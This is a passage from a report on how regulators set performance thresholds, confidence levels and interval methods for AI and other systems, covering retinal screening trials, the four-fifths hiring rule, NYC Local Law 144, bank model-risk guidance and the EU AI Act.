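(1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 1.04 × √(0.85 × 0.15))² / 0.10² ≈ 149,

and the trial planned for 149 people with the disease. The same formula with 90% power gives the planned 682 people without it. A trial that expected a sensitivity of 85% and had to prove more than 85% would have had almost no chance of success at any size.

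In a sensitivity analysis, Abràmoff and colleagues assumed that the system was wrong about all 40 participants who lacked a complete expert grading. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with an interval from 76.7% to 84.2%. They concluded that the result would still rule out the null hypothesis, which is true for a null hypothesis of 75% sensitivity but not for one of 85%.

The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, gives 85.0% and 82.5% as "performance thresholds" but does not mention the 75%, so someone who read only the summary would probably misunderstand what the lower bound had to exceed. Abràmoff and colleagues define success only through the null hypotheses, although the two documents together resemble the vaccine criterion, with a hoped-for estimate of 85% and a lower bound that must exceed 75%. By an exact calculation, detecting about 161 of 198 cases (81%) would have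 been enough to reject 75%, despite an estimate below 85%. A lower bound above 85% would have required detecting about 179 cases (90%).

A system with a sensitivity of 85% misses 150 of every 1,000 people with the disease, and one with a sensitivity of 75% misses 250. The trial gives strong evidence against a sensitivity of 75%. It does not establish that sensitivity is above 85%, because a system with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would detect 173 or more of the 198 cases about 20% of the time.

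The trial otherwise followed the safeguards for a qualification set. An outside firm locked the system before the study and held the results in escrow, and nobody analysed them early. The trial also tested the system under realistic conditions. Staff with no experience of retinal photography took the pictures after four hours of training. An almost identical system had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, so a lower bound from that dataset would have been far too optimistic for the clinic. However, 101 of the 198 people with the disease came from a group that the researchers had enriched with higher-risk patients, and the researchers corrected specificity for this enrichment but not sensitivity.

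### Performance goals for later devices

When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it also created a regulation for retinal diagnostic software, 21 CFR 886.1100, with "special controls" that later products of this kind must meet. Two of these controls concern statistics:

- "Statistical analysis must provide confidence intervals for each performance metric."
- Where one patient supplies several samples, the analysis "must not assume statistical independence without adequate justification".

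The regulation does not set a minimum sensitivity, a confidence level or a method for calculating the interval. Each developer proposes its own performance goals, usually after discussion with the agency. The second control is the legal counterpart of the rule that evaluators should resample patients rather than images.

AEYE-DS, a later product that also detects diabetic retinopathy, had stricter goals. Its first study aimed for 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity, according to *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* by Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the company. Innolitics lists these as criteria for the lower one-sided 97.5% bound, and the results were 83.30% and 88.22%.

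The study narrowly met its sensitivity goal, which the 93% estimate alone does not show. The published percentages correspond to 53 detected cases out of 57, for which the Wilson formula gives exactly the reported bound. With one more missed patient, the bound would have been 81.1% and the study would have fallen short of its goal.

The same study also tested a version with two photographs per eye instead of one. Its lower bound on specificity was 85.18%, below the 87% goal. The 510k Database entry lists one photograph per eye as the primary outcome and two as a secondary outcome, so this miss did not determine whether the study succeeded. The FDA cleared the device on 10 November 2022, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* record.

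Two further studies used a handheld camera, and the lower ends of their intervals for sensitivity were 79% and 80%, both below the first study's goal of 82%. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues nevertheless report that the system exceeded its predefined goals in all three studies, so either the goals for the handheld camera were lower or the comparison used the point estimates. A published claim that a device "exceeded its performance goal" is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer reports the goal, the confidence level and whether the point estimate or the lower bound had to exceed the goal.

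The FDA's broader draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, issued in January 2025, covers products from design to monitoring after launch. It recommends that developers report performance with confidence intervals and separately for relevant subgroups, but it sets no common pass mark. That is reasonable for guidance covering devices as different as eye screening tools and heart monitors, but it means the pass mark, the most important number, has to be negotiated for each product.

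### The four-fifths rule in hiring

In 1978 four US federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which apply to tests, interviews and any other method of choosing staff. Under their four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat the selection rate for a race, sex or ethnic group as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. The ratio is a point estimate, so the basic rule does not account for the number of applicants.

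Suppose a screening system selects 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women. The ratio is 0.76, which is below the limit, but its 95% interval runs from 0.55 to 1.04, and the difference in selection rates is not statistically significant (p = 0.09). At a larger employer, the system selects 500 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women. The ratio is 0.84, which satisfies the rule, but the difference in selection rates is statistically significant (p < 0.001).

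Under the guidelines, a difference that breaks the rule may not count as adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, and one that meets the rule may count if it is both statistically and practically significant. Small samples often break the rule by chance. If a system selects half of each of two groups on average, the ratio of their selection rates still falls below 0.80 about one time in ten with 100 applicants per group, and roughly four times in ten with 20.

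The guidelines do not name a confidence level. In a 1977 case about teacher hiring, the US Supreme Court treated a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as suspicious. This kind of test checks whether the groups' selection rates are equal, not whether their ratio is at least 0.80. It also places the burden of proof on whoever alleges discrimination, whereas a lower-bound gate would place it on the employer. An employer whose system selects both groups at the same 50% rate would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of showing with 95% confidence that the ratio is at least 0.80.

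Federal enforcement has also weakened. An executive order of April 2025 told US agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes alone. Overall accuracy cannot replace checks for unequal outcomes. *RISED* refers to reviews of hiring algorithms that found violations of the four-fifths rule even where overall accuracy looked acceptable.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace decisions about hiring and promotion. The employer needs an independent bias audit from the past year and must publish a summary of it. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

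The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. It also doesn't require a confidence interval. The city's rules allow the auditor to leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary explains why and gives the group's size and rate. A percentage is a poor measure of evidence, since 2% of 10,000 applicants is 200 people, enough for a fairly precise estimate, but 2% of 200 is only four. A minimum number of applicants in each group, or an interval around each ratio, would have addressed this directly.

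### Model risk in US and UK banks

From 2011 to 2026, the main US guidance on bank models was a letter, SR 11-7. It recommended independent validation and comparing forecasts with actual outcomes, generally using expected ranges or confidence intervals around the forecasts, but let banks set the thresholds. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The Federal Reserve expects the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

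Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC's statement that the new guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements". Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. A US bank therefore cannot cite it as the source of a 95% confidence level or an 80% threshold.

The guidance also excludes much of what banks now want to approve. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, it does not apply to generative or agentic AI but covers other AI models. It therefore covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not a language model that drafts credit memos, like the ones in the global bank's pilot. Ali and colleagues still list SR 11-7 as part of the framework for bank models. Their own design goes further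 than the US guidance by requiring decisions to be based on conservative bounds from the second of its four evaluation levels upwards.

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Its five principles cover identifying models and their risk, governance, development and use, independent validation, and steps to limit the remaining risk. A bank has to test its models and act on poor results, but it chooses the performance metrics, the thresholds and the method for handling uncertainty.

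One older banking rule is much more specific. Under the international Basel rules, a bank's trading model estimates a daily loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. Supervisors count the days, out of 250 trading days, when the actual loss was larger. Up to four put the model in a green zone, five to nine in yellow and ten or more in red, and the capital requirement rises with the count.

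These zones resemble a three-way gate, but with the burden of proof reversed. A correct model leaves the green zone about 11% of the time. A model that understates risk, so that losses exceed its estimate on 2% of days, stays in the green zone about 44% of the time. A bank that used the same rule to approve models before launch would let many weak ones through.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which include those used for credit scoring and hiring, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must declare its accuracy level and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The Article sets no minimum and does not require an interval around the declared level. A provider could declare 87% accuracy whether it tested the system on 100 cases or 10,000, although the technical documentation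 must include the test reports.

Article 9, on risk management, comes closer to a gate. It requires testing before a system goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The word "prior" rules out moving the threshold after seeing the result. The Act does not define "probabilistic thresholds", which could mean a required success rate, such as 80% of cases, or a requirement that the system meet a standard with a stated probability. A lower-bound gate satisfies both readings because it specifies a rate and a confidence level, whereas a raw score rule satisfies only the first.

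For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, the provider checks its own compliance. It therefore chooses the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the system has passed. The authorities can inspect the documents later.

Technical standards could add the missing detail. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, have been drafting one on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, a system that meets it is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. A rule in the standard on sample sizes or confidence intervals would therefore carry considerable weight, even though the standard would be voluntary.

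The Act's obligations for standalone high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, part of the EU's Digital Omnibus package, has postponed them. Ali and colleagues give the new date as December 2027.

The United States has no equivalent law for AI systems in general. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and, as *RISED* notes, calls for quantitative evidence without prescribing metrics or thresholds. NIST AI 800-3 explains how to compute intervals but does not require a system to achieve any particular result before it is used.

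### Who sets the threshold, the level and the method

| Decision | What decides | Threshold | Confidence level | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic drugs, US | both ends of an interval | FDA: 80% and 125% | FDA: 90%, two-sided | FDA: interval for a ratio of averages |
| COVID-19 vaccines, 2020 | estimate and lower bound | FDA: 50% and 30% | developer, adjusted for repeated looks | developer |
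| COVID-19 vaccines, 2023 | estimate and lower bound | developer, with justification | developer, adjusted for repeated looks | developer |
| IDx-DR | two lower bounds | company with FDA input: 75% and 77.5% | trial plan: 97.5%, one-sided | trial plan: logistic regression |
| AEYE-DS, first study | two lower bounds | study goals: 82% and 87% | 97.5%, one-sided | matches the Wilson formula |
| Four-fifths rule | point estimate, with caveats | federal agencies: 80% | none stated | none stated |
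| Local Law 144 | nothing; the employer publishes ratios | none | none | city: formula for the ratio |
| Bank models, US and UK | neither | bank | bank | bank |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | neither | provider | provider | provider, perhaps guided by a standard |

Regulators are most willing to set a threshold when many similar products face the same test, as with generic drugs and pandemic vaccines. AI systems vary more, and the same score can be excellent on one task and dangerous on another. That variation explains why the AI Act contains no single pass mark. It is a weaker reason for leaving out the confidence level, because a 95% bound means the same thing on every task. A regulator could require every provider to report a one-sided 95% bound and the number of independent cases without deciding how accurate each system must be.

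None of these texts requires a bootstrap. Where they call for an interval, they let the developer choose how to calculate it, except for generic drugs, where they prescribe a different method. The retinal trials, the closest precedents for a pass/fail decision on an AI system, used a regression model and what appears to be the Wilson formula. An organisation can still use a bootstrap, but it has to defend the choice on statistical grounds.
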